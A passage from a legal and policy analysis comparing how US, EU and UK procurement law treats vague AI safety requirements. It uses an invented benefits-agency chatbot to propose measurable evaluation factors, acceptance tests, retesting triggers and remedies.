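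A developer could not win in Britain merely by proving that its staff and a rival's had read "free of harmful bias" differently. But the law firm Pinsent Masons points out that judges will hear evidence explaining technical terms or context. The developer could therefore show that specialists use "bias" for both unequal accuracy and slanted language, and argue that the document does not make clear which the agency meant. Unlike a developer protesting after the deadline in the United States, it would not have to prove that the ambiguity was latent.

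A supplier challenging a vague requirement would still have to act quickly. British law normally gives it 30 days from when it knew, or should have known, of the grounds for its claim, and a judge may well decide that the supplier should have noticed a vague word on first reading. EU countries set their own deadlines. In *eVigilo* (2015), the Court of Justice allowed a late challenge by a diligent bidder that could understand the criteria only after the buyer explained its decision. This exception resembles the American rule on latent ambiguity.

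### Clear, measurable and specific

The Procurement Act 2023 replaced the EU-based rules in most of the United Kingdom in February 2025, though Scotland kept its own version. Section 23 requires award criteria to relate to the subject matter of the contract, to be "sufficiently clear, measurable and specific", and to be a proportionate way of assessing offers. The buyer must also describe how it will assess offers against the criteria.

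A criterion can probably be "measurable" without being numerical. The Cabinet Office's *Guidance on Assessing Competitive Tenders* (2024) says buyers should publish any scoring matrix their evaluators will use, and may state the importance of criteria by ranking or by percentage. A five-point scale for "approach to safe AI" could therefore qualify if the buyer explained what earned each score. A buyer may also argue for some deference, because the Act requires the buyer to be "satisfied" that its criteria meet these tests.

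Two other rules in the Act would affect the chatbot competition. The first requires an agency to assess the supplier separately from its offer. The agency may set conditions on the supplier's legal and financial capacity or its technical ability, but it must ignore how well the supplier met them when it rates the offer. A requirement for "a trustworthy developer" fits poorly both as a condition on the supplier and as a criterion for rating the offer.

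The second lets a buyer refine its criteria during a multi-stage competition if it reserved the right to do so at the start. The benefits agency could announce "safety of advice" as a criterion, test prototypes, and then add sub-criteria on appeal deadlines and refusals before inviting final offers. According to the guidance, it probably could not add a pass-or-fail error limit at that point. It also could not make a change that would have kept an eliminated supplier in the competition.

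No published judgment appears to have decided how clear, measurable or specific a criterion must be under section 23. Martin (2026), in *Procurement Act 2023 first legal challenge*, expects later rulings on evaluation standards and considers the Cabinet Office's guidance persuasive but not binding.

The first judgment under the Act concerned hospital car parks in Wales. Parkingeye, which ran them, sued after losing the new contract, and its claim automatically stopped the health authorities from signing with the winner. Keyser (2026), in *Parkingeye Limited v Velindre University NHS Trust & Anor*, refused to lift that suspension. According to Beale & Co, another law firm, the judge took the Act's starting point to be that a suspension should generally last until trial, and did not decide whether the competition was lawful. The authorities sought permission to appeal (Pinsent Masons, 2026).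 If the ruling stands, a plausible claim about a vague AI criterion could freeze an award for much longer than GAO's 100 days.

Courts have also not settled how much the older case law still counts. CMS's *Parkingeye Limited v Velindre University NHS Trust* (2026) treats the ruling as a sign that the new regime differs in substance from the EU-based one. But in a later case against the London borough of Southwark, a judge relied on established principles when he ordered the council to disclose anonymized records of how it had scored other bidders (Squire Patton Boggs' *Opening the evaluation file* (2026)). Courts will probably keep using the hypothetical bidder as well, because a judge needs some reader in mind to decide whether a criterion is "sufficiently clear".

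### The chatbot under three systems

The table gives the likely result if a bidder objected in time. These are predictions, because no court in the EU or Britain appears to have ruled on wording like this.

| Wording | United States | European Union | Britain under the 2023 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shall be safe, trustworthy and free of harmful bias", as a pass-or-fail requirement | Could go either way | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful |
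| "Approach to safe and responsible AI", with no instructions | Open to challenge | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful |
| The same factor, with instructions to describe testing, staff and past incidents | Probably lawful | Uncertain | Probably lawful if the agency explains its scoring |
| Points for bias scores that the agency cannot check | Probably lawful if announced | Unlawful | Doubtful |

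The third row is the hardest to predict for the EU. The agency would have named topics, which North Holland barely did, and *TNS Dimarso* gives the agency some leeway in scoring. But a bidder could still argue that it can't tell from the word "safe" whether the agency cares more about wrong deadlines or offensive language, and two careful bidders might interpret the word differently.

### Why the results differ

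EU procurement law exists largely to open each country's public contracts to companies from the others. A vague criterion makes it easy to favour a local firm, and a foreign bidder is less likely to know what officials in Haarlem mean by "responsible". The Court therefore reads the documents as a potential bidder from anywhere in the EU would. American federal agencies mostly buy within one national market, and protest law gives them more discretion to decide what they need.

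The two systems also place the burden of unclear drafting on different parties. In the United States, much of it falls on bidders, because GAO may count it against them if they did not question unclear terms before the deadline. European bidders face deadlines too, but the buyer must write clearly whether or not anyone asks for clarification.

The wording of the test explains only part of the difference. Judges in Luxembourg and Edinburgh applied the same European standard, but the coffee clause failed and the Scottish criteria passed. Most European disputes end in national courts, which may be more sympathetic to a buyer than the Court of Justice was to North Holland, so the EU column in the table may overstate a bidder's chances.

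### The EU's model clauses for AI

A group of public buyers and experts supported by the European Commission drafted voluntary model contract clauses for AI and updated them in March 2025. One version is for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter one is for other systems. The lighter version might suit a chatbot that only explains benefit rules, but one that assesses whether a claimant qualifies would probably count as high-risk.

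The high-risk version turns much of the AI Act into promises by the supplier. Most of these promises cover work that an auditor could check for. The buyer fills in the details in annexes.

| Topic | What the clauses make concrete | What the buyer still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The supplier identifies, tests for and reduces risks | The system's intended purpose, on which the risks depend |
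| Records | Technical documentation, instructions for use and automatic logs | Any extra detail it needs |
| Human oversight | The design must let people supervise the system | The particular measures |
| Accuracy | An appropriate level for the intended purpose | The measure and the level |
| Explanation | Help in explaining individual outcomes to the people affected | How the agency will use that help |
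| Audit | The buyer may check compliance | The practical arrangements |

These clauses are stronger than GSA's in one respect, because the supplier generally has to ensure a result, whereas GSA asks for reasonable efforts on accuracy. But the drafters had to leave open the level of accuracy, the term most relevant to a claimant who gets a wrong deadline, because a tolerable error rate for a benefits chatbot would be wrong for a medical scanner. If the agency leaves that annex empty, it would have to argue that 40 wrong deadlines in a month fall short of an "appropriate" level, which is not much easier than proving a lack of reasonable effort.

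An EU agency should not leave the annex blank and plan to agree a figure with the winner. The Court's judgment on the coffee contract requires a buyer to define the subject matter from the start, and a losing bidder could argue that it would have bid a different price for a 5% error rate than for 1%.

The clauses also leave payment, liability, acceptance of the finished system and ownership of intellectual property to the main contract. If that contract has no price reductions for breach, the buyer may recover little even when the breach is clear.

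### Reform and official guidance

The European Commission's programme for 2026 includes a revision of the procurement directives. Its aims include simpler procedures and a preference for European products in strategic sectors. A proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it, so Article 67 continues to apply.

Britain has published advice on buying AI but no standard safety clause comparable to GSA's clause on language models. Under its 2020 guidelines on AI procurement, buyers should describe the problem instead of prescribing a solution, and consider technical and ethical limitations when they evaluate offers. The government's *AI Playbook* of February 2025 adds general principles, such as using AI responsibly and keeping meaningful human control. Neither sets a minimum safety standard. An official who used the playbook's phrase "uses AI responsibly"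 as an award criterion would still have to make it clear, measurable and specific.

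## What drafting makes an AI safety requirement hold?

The benefits agency can keep the words "safe, trustworthy and free of harmful bias" if it ties them to something that evaluators, the vendor and a judge can check. That takes work, and there are legitimate reasons to leave a requirement open.

### The case for open wording

A contract that runs for several years will probably outlast several AI models, and a requirement written around one model's weaknesses may miss those of its replacement. On 30 September 2026, according to Zava, Anthropic told developers that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, which gave customers 61 days to move to a successor.

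Publishing a test also lets bidders tune a chatbot to answer the test questions without improving it elsewhere. ACT, which represents small technology companies, objected to undisclosed benchmarks but accepted this as a reason for keeping particular tests secret.

The agency may not know all the risks in advance. Officials buying their first chatbot will foresee that it could give claimants wrong deadlines, but they may not foresee that a claimant will paste in a relative's medical file, or mention a violent partner while asking about a change of address. A broad duty to be "safe" might cover both of these unforeseen cases.

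Federal agencies are also supposed to describe the results they want and let the vendor choose the method, an approach called performance-based acquisition. If the agency specifies which filters to use and they fail, the vendor can blame the agency's design.

These are good arguments for keeping a general aim, but they don't justify leaving everything else open. Performance-based buying requires the agency to define the result, and "shall be safe" defines neither a result nor a method. The agency can hide the test questions to reduce the risk of gaming and still publish the topics, the scoring rules and the pass mark. ACT asked for roughly that, "a high-level and immutable description" of the benchmarks when the parties sign. It warned that companies would otherwise raise their prices to cover the cost of fixing a fault they could not foresee.

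"Immutable" goes too far if the agency discovers a new harm in the fifth month. A better clause would let the agency look for any harm and switch the chatbot off if it found one. But the agency could deduct payment or terminate for cause only over tests in the contract, and the parties would have to amend the contract to add another. The Raytheon settlement showed that cybersecurity rules already combine a general aim with definite duties.

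### The parts of a durable requirement

| Part | Failure it prevents | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| A stated harm and setting | Bidders design for different dangers | Factor and clause |
| A definition, or a named standard with its version | The two sides read a word differently, or the standard changes during the contract | Factor and clause |
| Evidence that bidders must submit | Evaluators penalize a bidder for omitting something nobody requested | Factor |
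| Ratings that match the factor | Bidders cannot tell whether the agency is rating results or plans | Factor |
| An acceptance test with a sample size, a pass mark and a named tester | The agency launches a chatbot because of a lucky or selective result | Clause |
| Retesting after model changes | The vendor wins with one model and delivers a worse one | Clause |
| Notice periods | The agency learns of a change from claimants' complaints | Clause |
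| Graded remedies | The agency has to choose between tolerating a fault and ending the contract | Clause |
| A way to dispute a result | A mistake in the answer key leads to a termination | Clause |

The evaluation factor should include what officials need to compare offers, and the contract clause should include what they would have to prove to enforce it. Both should use the same definitions, or the agency could pay extra for one kind of safety when the contract promises another. Bidders need to see the clause before they bid, because a stricter pass mark costs more to meet.

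The version of a standard that a contract cites matters because standards bodies revise their standards. In 2024 NIST published a third revision of SP 800-171, its list of cybersecurity controls. The Pentagon's contract clause applied whichever version was current when a solicitation came out, so the Pentagon had to issue a class deviation to keep contractors on the second revision.

The trigger for retesting is hard to draft. GSA's June draft defined a material change as "any modification that could affect the trustworthiness, security, or operational integrity" of the contract. ACT replied that developers and automated tools may change a system hundreds or thousands of times a day, and that almost any change could have such an effect. It cited a reworded error message that had caused a software failure. But ACT's own wording, "any change likely to affect" the same qualities after weighing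 the risk, is just as vague and leaves the judgment to the vendor. A list of triggers would be clearer, and could include a new model version, new standing instructions, different filters, a lower reasoning setting and new source documents.

An agency that plans to retest should keep its questions, answer key and scoring software under its own control. Zava points out that OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard, a tool for testing models, to shut down on the same day that Anthropic retired the Claude version. A customer that relied on both would have lost its model and its means of testing a replacement at the same time.

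Vendors need a way to dispute test results because testers make mistakes, as Google's researchers found when they audited their own benchmark. The law firm Baker Botts objected that GSA's March draft did not let a vendor see the results or challenge the method before the government acted. According to Pullin and colleagues, the June draft required the government to reveal its methods only when it took adverse action over bias. The agency is right to act first when it orders a suspension, because claimants should not keep getting bad advice while the parties argue. But before it deducts money or terminates for cause, the agency should show the vendor which answers it counted as wrong.

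Both sides also need the records to be preserved. GSA's final clause requires the vendor to delete government data when the contract ends, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. An agency that expects a dispute should direct the vendor in writing to keep the test logs.

### When the vendor resells another company's model

Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool runs on another developer's model, which the company uses under a click-through agreement it cannot negotiate. The company can promise the department 30 days' notice of a new model, but can keep that promise only if the developer gives it enough warning.

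Contract lawyers deal with this through flowdown, in which the main vendor passes its duties on to its suppliers. The Energy Department requires its whole AI clause to flow down to subcontractors at every tier. But a developer with millions of other customers might well refuse annual neutrality checks just to keep one reseller. For many open-source components, there is nobody to accept the duties, because the licence supplies the software "as is".

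GSA's final clause is narrower and reaches only subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", as Will reports. This rule is sensible for privacy but fits safety less well. If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, the developer may never see government data, even though it knows most about how it trained the model and what went wrong.

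As a middle course, the Coalition for Government Procurement, a suppliers' association, asked GSA in its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* to list the specific duties that vendors must secure from their providers, as the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules do for cloud companies. For the benefits chatbot, a short list would be enough: warning before a model is retired, continued access to the old version during testing, the logs behind any score the vendor relies on, and help investigating errors. The vendor should remain responsible for the test results, because it chose the model and the agency has no contract with the developer. A vendor that runs its own copy of an open model can provide continued access itself, since the developer cannot withdraw that copy.

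Anthropic's 61 days' notice would leave the agency enough time for a 30-day trial of the successor, if the successor was already available. GSA's clause gives the vendor five business days to pass on a developer's notice, so the agency would still have about 54 days.

### The chatbot requirement, rewritten

The agency's specification and evaluation factor are invented, and so are the replacements below. Another agency would choose different figures. A real solicitation would also have to cover the Unbiased AI Principles, preferably in a separate clause.

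The new evaluation factor:

> **Accuracy and fairness of advice.** The chatbot will answer the public's questions about eligibility, forms and appeals in English and Spanish, and no caseworker will check its answers first. The agency will rate how well each offer protects claimants from harmful errors and unequal advice, as defined in paragraph (b) of the contract clause. Each bidder must submit (1) access to the chatbot, with the model and settings offered; (2) the results of every accuracy and bias test it has run on that version, including failed tests; and (3) a plan of up to ten pages for testing the chatbot, correcting errors and checking new versions. The agency will ask every bidder's chatbot the same 1,000 unpublished questions, and caseworkers will score the answers without knowing which chatbot gave them. An offer will be rated Outstanding if the chatbot makes 5 or fewer harmful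 errors and the plan names a tester, a schedule and a correction deadline for each type of harmful error and for unequal advice. It will be rated Acceptable if the chatbot makes 30 or fewer harmful errors and the plan covers each type of harmful error and unequal advice. Any other offer will be rated Unacceptable. Testing by outside specialists may earn a strength, but a bidder will not receive a weakness for testing with its own staff.

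The new clause:

> (a) *Purpose.* The Contractor shall provide a chatbot that gives claimants safe and trustworthy advice, free of harmful bias. Paragraphs (b) to (j) state everything that the agency will measure for acceptance, deductions and termination for cause.
>
> (b) *Definitions.* A "harmful error" is an answer that (1) conflicts with the agency's Benefit Rules in force that day on eligibility, a form or a deadline; (2) omits the right to appeal when a claimant asks about a refusal; or (3) insults a claimant, or attributes dishonesty, laziness or low intelligence to a group. An "unneeded refusal" is a failure to answer a question that the Benefit Rules answer. "Unequal advice" means more harmful errors for one group of claimants than for another when the facts that affect the benefit are the same. An error does not count if incorrect information from the agency caused it.
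>
> (c) *Acceptance test.* Before launch, the agency will test the chatbot as configured for the public. It will ask 3,200 different questions from a private question bank. The chatbot may make no more than 48 harmful errors and 160 unneeded refusals. The agency will also ask 800 matched pairs of questions for each of four characteristics: language, age, sex and race. For each characteristic, the number of harmful errors may differ between the two groups by no more than 12. The agency pays no monthly fee until the chatbot passes.
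>
> (d) *Changes.* The Contractor shall give 30 days' written notice before it installs a new model or version, and shall keep the old one running until the new one passes the test in paragraph (c). Before it changes the standing instructions, filters, reasoning setting or source documents, the Contractor shall run the agency's 500-question check and send the results. It shall not release a change that produces more than 15 harmful errors. It may make an emergency correction at once if it tells the agency within 24 hours.
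>
> (e) *Errors in service.* The Contractor shall report a harmful error within two business days of learning of it. The chatbot may give no more than 10 wrong appeal deadlines a month, counting only those that the agency confirms.
>
> (f) *Remedies.* The agency may switch off any topic at once. It may deduct $500 for each confirmed wrong deadline above the monthly limit. If the chatbot fails a test or exceeds the limit, the Contractor shall correct the fault and pass a new test within 30 days. The agency may terminate for cause if the chatbot fails that new test, or exceeds the limit in three months out of six.
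>
> (g) *Disputed results.* Before it deducts money or terminates for cause, the agency shall show the Contractor each answer that it counted as an error, with its reasons. The Contractor has 10 business days to object. Each side will then choose a benefits specialist, and those two will choose a third. The three will rescore the disputed answers by majority vote. Either side may still bring a contract claim.
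>
> (h) *Developer's duties.* If another company supplies the model, the Contractor shall obtain its written promise to give at least 60 days' notice of retirement, to keep the old version available for that time, to supply the logs behind any test result in the Contractor's offer, and to help investigate harmful errors. The Contractor remains responsible for passing every test.
>
> (i) *New harms.* The agency may test for any other harm and may switch off a topic because of the result. Such a test cannot justify a deduction or a termination for cause until the parties add it to this contract.
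>
> (j) *Records.* The Contractor shall keep all test logs until the parties have settled every claim, despite any duty to delete government data.

The factor's rating bands are wide because the difference between 12 and 16 errors in 1,000 answers is too small to show which chatbot is better. The pass mark in paragraph (c) is designed to show an error rate below 2%, but a chatbot with a true rate of 1.5% would pass only slightly more than half the time, so a careful bidder would aim for about 1%. The monthly limit is less strict than it may look because it covers only wrong appeal deadlines that the agency has confirmed.

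The $500 deduction has to be a reasonable estimate of what it costs the agency to find and correct a claimant's case, because courts do not enforce penalties in contracts. If the chatbot gave 40 wrong deadlines in a month, Bidder A would lose $15,000 under this clause, compared with $1,500 if the agency deducted only those answers' share of the monthly fee.

| Old wording | New wording | What would settle a dispute |
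|---|---|---|
| "shall be" | Passes a test before launch and with each new model, and stays within a monthly limit | Test logs and a count of confirmed errors |
| "safe" | No more than 48 harmful errors in 3,200 answers | The Benefit Rules |
| "trustworthy" | No more than 160 unneeded refusals, 30 days' notice of a new model, and errors reported within two business days | Logs and dates |
| "free of harmful bias" | Insults count as harmful errors, and matched groups get similar numbers of errors | A comparison of matched answers |
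| "approach to safe and responsible AI" | One test for every bidder, a list of documents and three defined ratings | The evaluators' score sheets |

The new wording covers both readings of "bias", so a bidder no longer has to guess whether the agency wants filters or equal accuracy. It also replaces a promise that no bidder could keep, because every current chatbot makes some errors. Corynne McSherry of EFF told Will that contractors and "the relatively educated public" should be able to understand AI requirements. Most claimants could follow this definition of a harmful error, though the rule on matched pairs would need some explanation.

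### How the official templates compare

The Energy Department's letter lists most of the parts of a durable requirement, including accuracy thresholds and a bias-testing plan. The office that needs the system must complete an AI impact assessment before the department issues a solicitation, which is a sensible time to identify the harm. Solicitations should describe the intended use and its limits, and the system must pass validation testing before deployment. The remedies escalate sensibly and include recording an uncorrected failure in the vendor's past-performance evaluation.

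However, the letter does not specify a sample size, a notice period or a minimum time for corrections, and it gives the vendor no procedure for contesting a test. Installing a new model does not automatically trigger a retest before the next annual check.

A template for many kinds of AI can't set one error rate for all of them. But the letter requires officials to insert the department's standard clause, which contains no thresholds, and says only that they "should" put thresholds in each solicitation. A hurried official could insert the clause and never set a threshold.

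That clause would give the benefits agency limited help with the 40 wrong deadlines. The vendor would have to take "reasonable corrective measures" against repeated inaccuracies, but only "within a mutually agreed timeframe", so it could delay by not agreeing to one. The clause also mentions safety only in connection with disclosures, change notices and monitoring tools, and never requires the system's answers to be safe.

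Judging by Harper's description, the Pentagon's three templates help more with the competition than with the contract that follows. The accompanying advice to define key terms and make the vendor's documents a formal part of the proposal would prevent some disputes over definitions and missing evidence. But the templates are about truth-seeking and neutrality, and Harper mentions no standard pass mark or procedure for disputing a result. A command buying a chatbot for maintenance crews would still have to write its own test of whether the repair advice is right.

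### Proposals from scholars and industry

Law professor David Rubenstein argued in *Acquiring Ethical AI* (2021) that agencies should assess an AI system's risks before buying it and consider ethics when choosing a winner. The Energy Department now asks for both in its letter. Unlike a minimum standard, an ethics factor gives companies a reason to do better than the minimum. But companies can compete on ethics only if the factor specifies what a better offer would contain.

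In *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, Tillipman (2026) found that the March draft addressed real gaps, including weak exit rights, too little authority to test and opaque supply chains. But she objected that GSA had combined buyer protections, sourcing rules and politically derived conditions in one overburdened clause. Separate clauses would be safer for the agency too. A dispute over "ideological content" should not delay a retest of appeal deadlines, and a court could strike down one clause and leave the other in force.

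State governments have a more basic problem: their AI contracts often say little about safety or fairness. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed contracts from California, Florida and Utah. It classed 77% of the provisions as boilerplate, and only 2.4% dealt with fairness and accountability. The paper recommends standard clauses aligned with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, closer review of riskier purchases, and a vendor fact sheet as a condition of every award and renewal. Standard clauses would help small offices that can't draft their own. But NIST's framework is a voluntary guide to managing risk and sets no minimum performance levels, so a vendor could follow it carefully and still sell a chatbot that gives wrong deadlines.

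Using widely available tests, as BSA prefers, would save money and make bidders' scores easier to compare. But developers have had time to tune their models to those tests, and none of the tests covers the agency's benefit rules. The agency could use a public test for general qualities and its own private questions for deadlines and forms.

### What precision costs

The new factor would probably reduce the number of bidders, because each one has to load the benefit rules into a working chatbot before it knows whether it will win. A small company may not be able to afford that. The agency could test only a few finalists, if it said so in the solicitation. Vague terms can also deter bidders. ACT argued that small firms often lack the legal staff to interpret them, while the Coalition for Government Procurement warned that burdensome duties would reduce the number of bidders and raise prices.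 There is little evidence on whether the test or vague terms would deter more bidders.

Testing also takes staff time. If a caseworker needs two minutes to score an answer, the acceptance test's 3,200 questions take about 107 hours, and 1,000 answers from each of five bidders take another 167. Someone also has to write the questions. Caseworkers need to score only the matched pairs whose answers differ, because an error that appears in both answers cancels out. This effort is reasonable for a $9 million order but not for a $50,000 office tool. The Coalition for Government Procurement suggested sorting AI by whether its role is incidental, supporting or central to the work, and an agency could reserve full testing for the central uses.

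Even a long test can miss a harm that nobody predicted. If the agency finds such a harm, paragraph (i) lets it switch off the topic, but it cannot recover money under this clause for the harm already done. The agency may also have to pay the vendor to accept the additional test.

A pass mark can also limit improvement, because a vendor that passes with 47 errors has no immediate financial reason to get down to 20. It may work mostly on preventing errors in appeal deadlines, which cost it $500 each, and neglect wrong forms, which cost it nothing until the next test. The agency can partly correct this by announcing that it will consider all harmful errors when it decides whether to extend the contract.

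An official may find the number embarrassing. To use the new clause, someone has to sign a document that accepts up to 48 harmful errors in a test, and reporters may quote it after a claimant loses money. Writing "shall be safe" instead avoids that embarrassment, but a chatbot bought under those words could make just as many errors.
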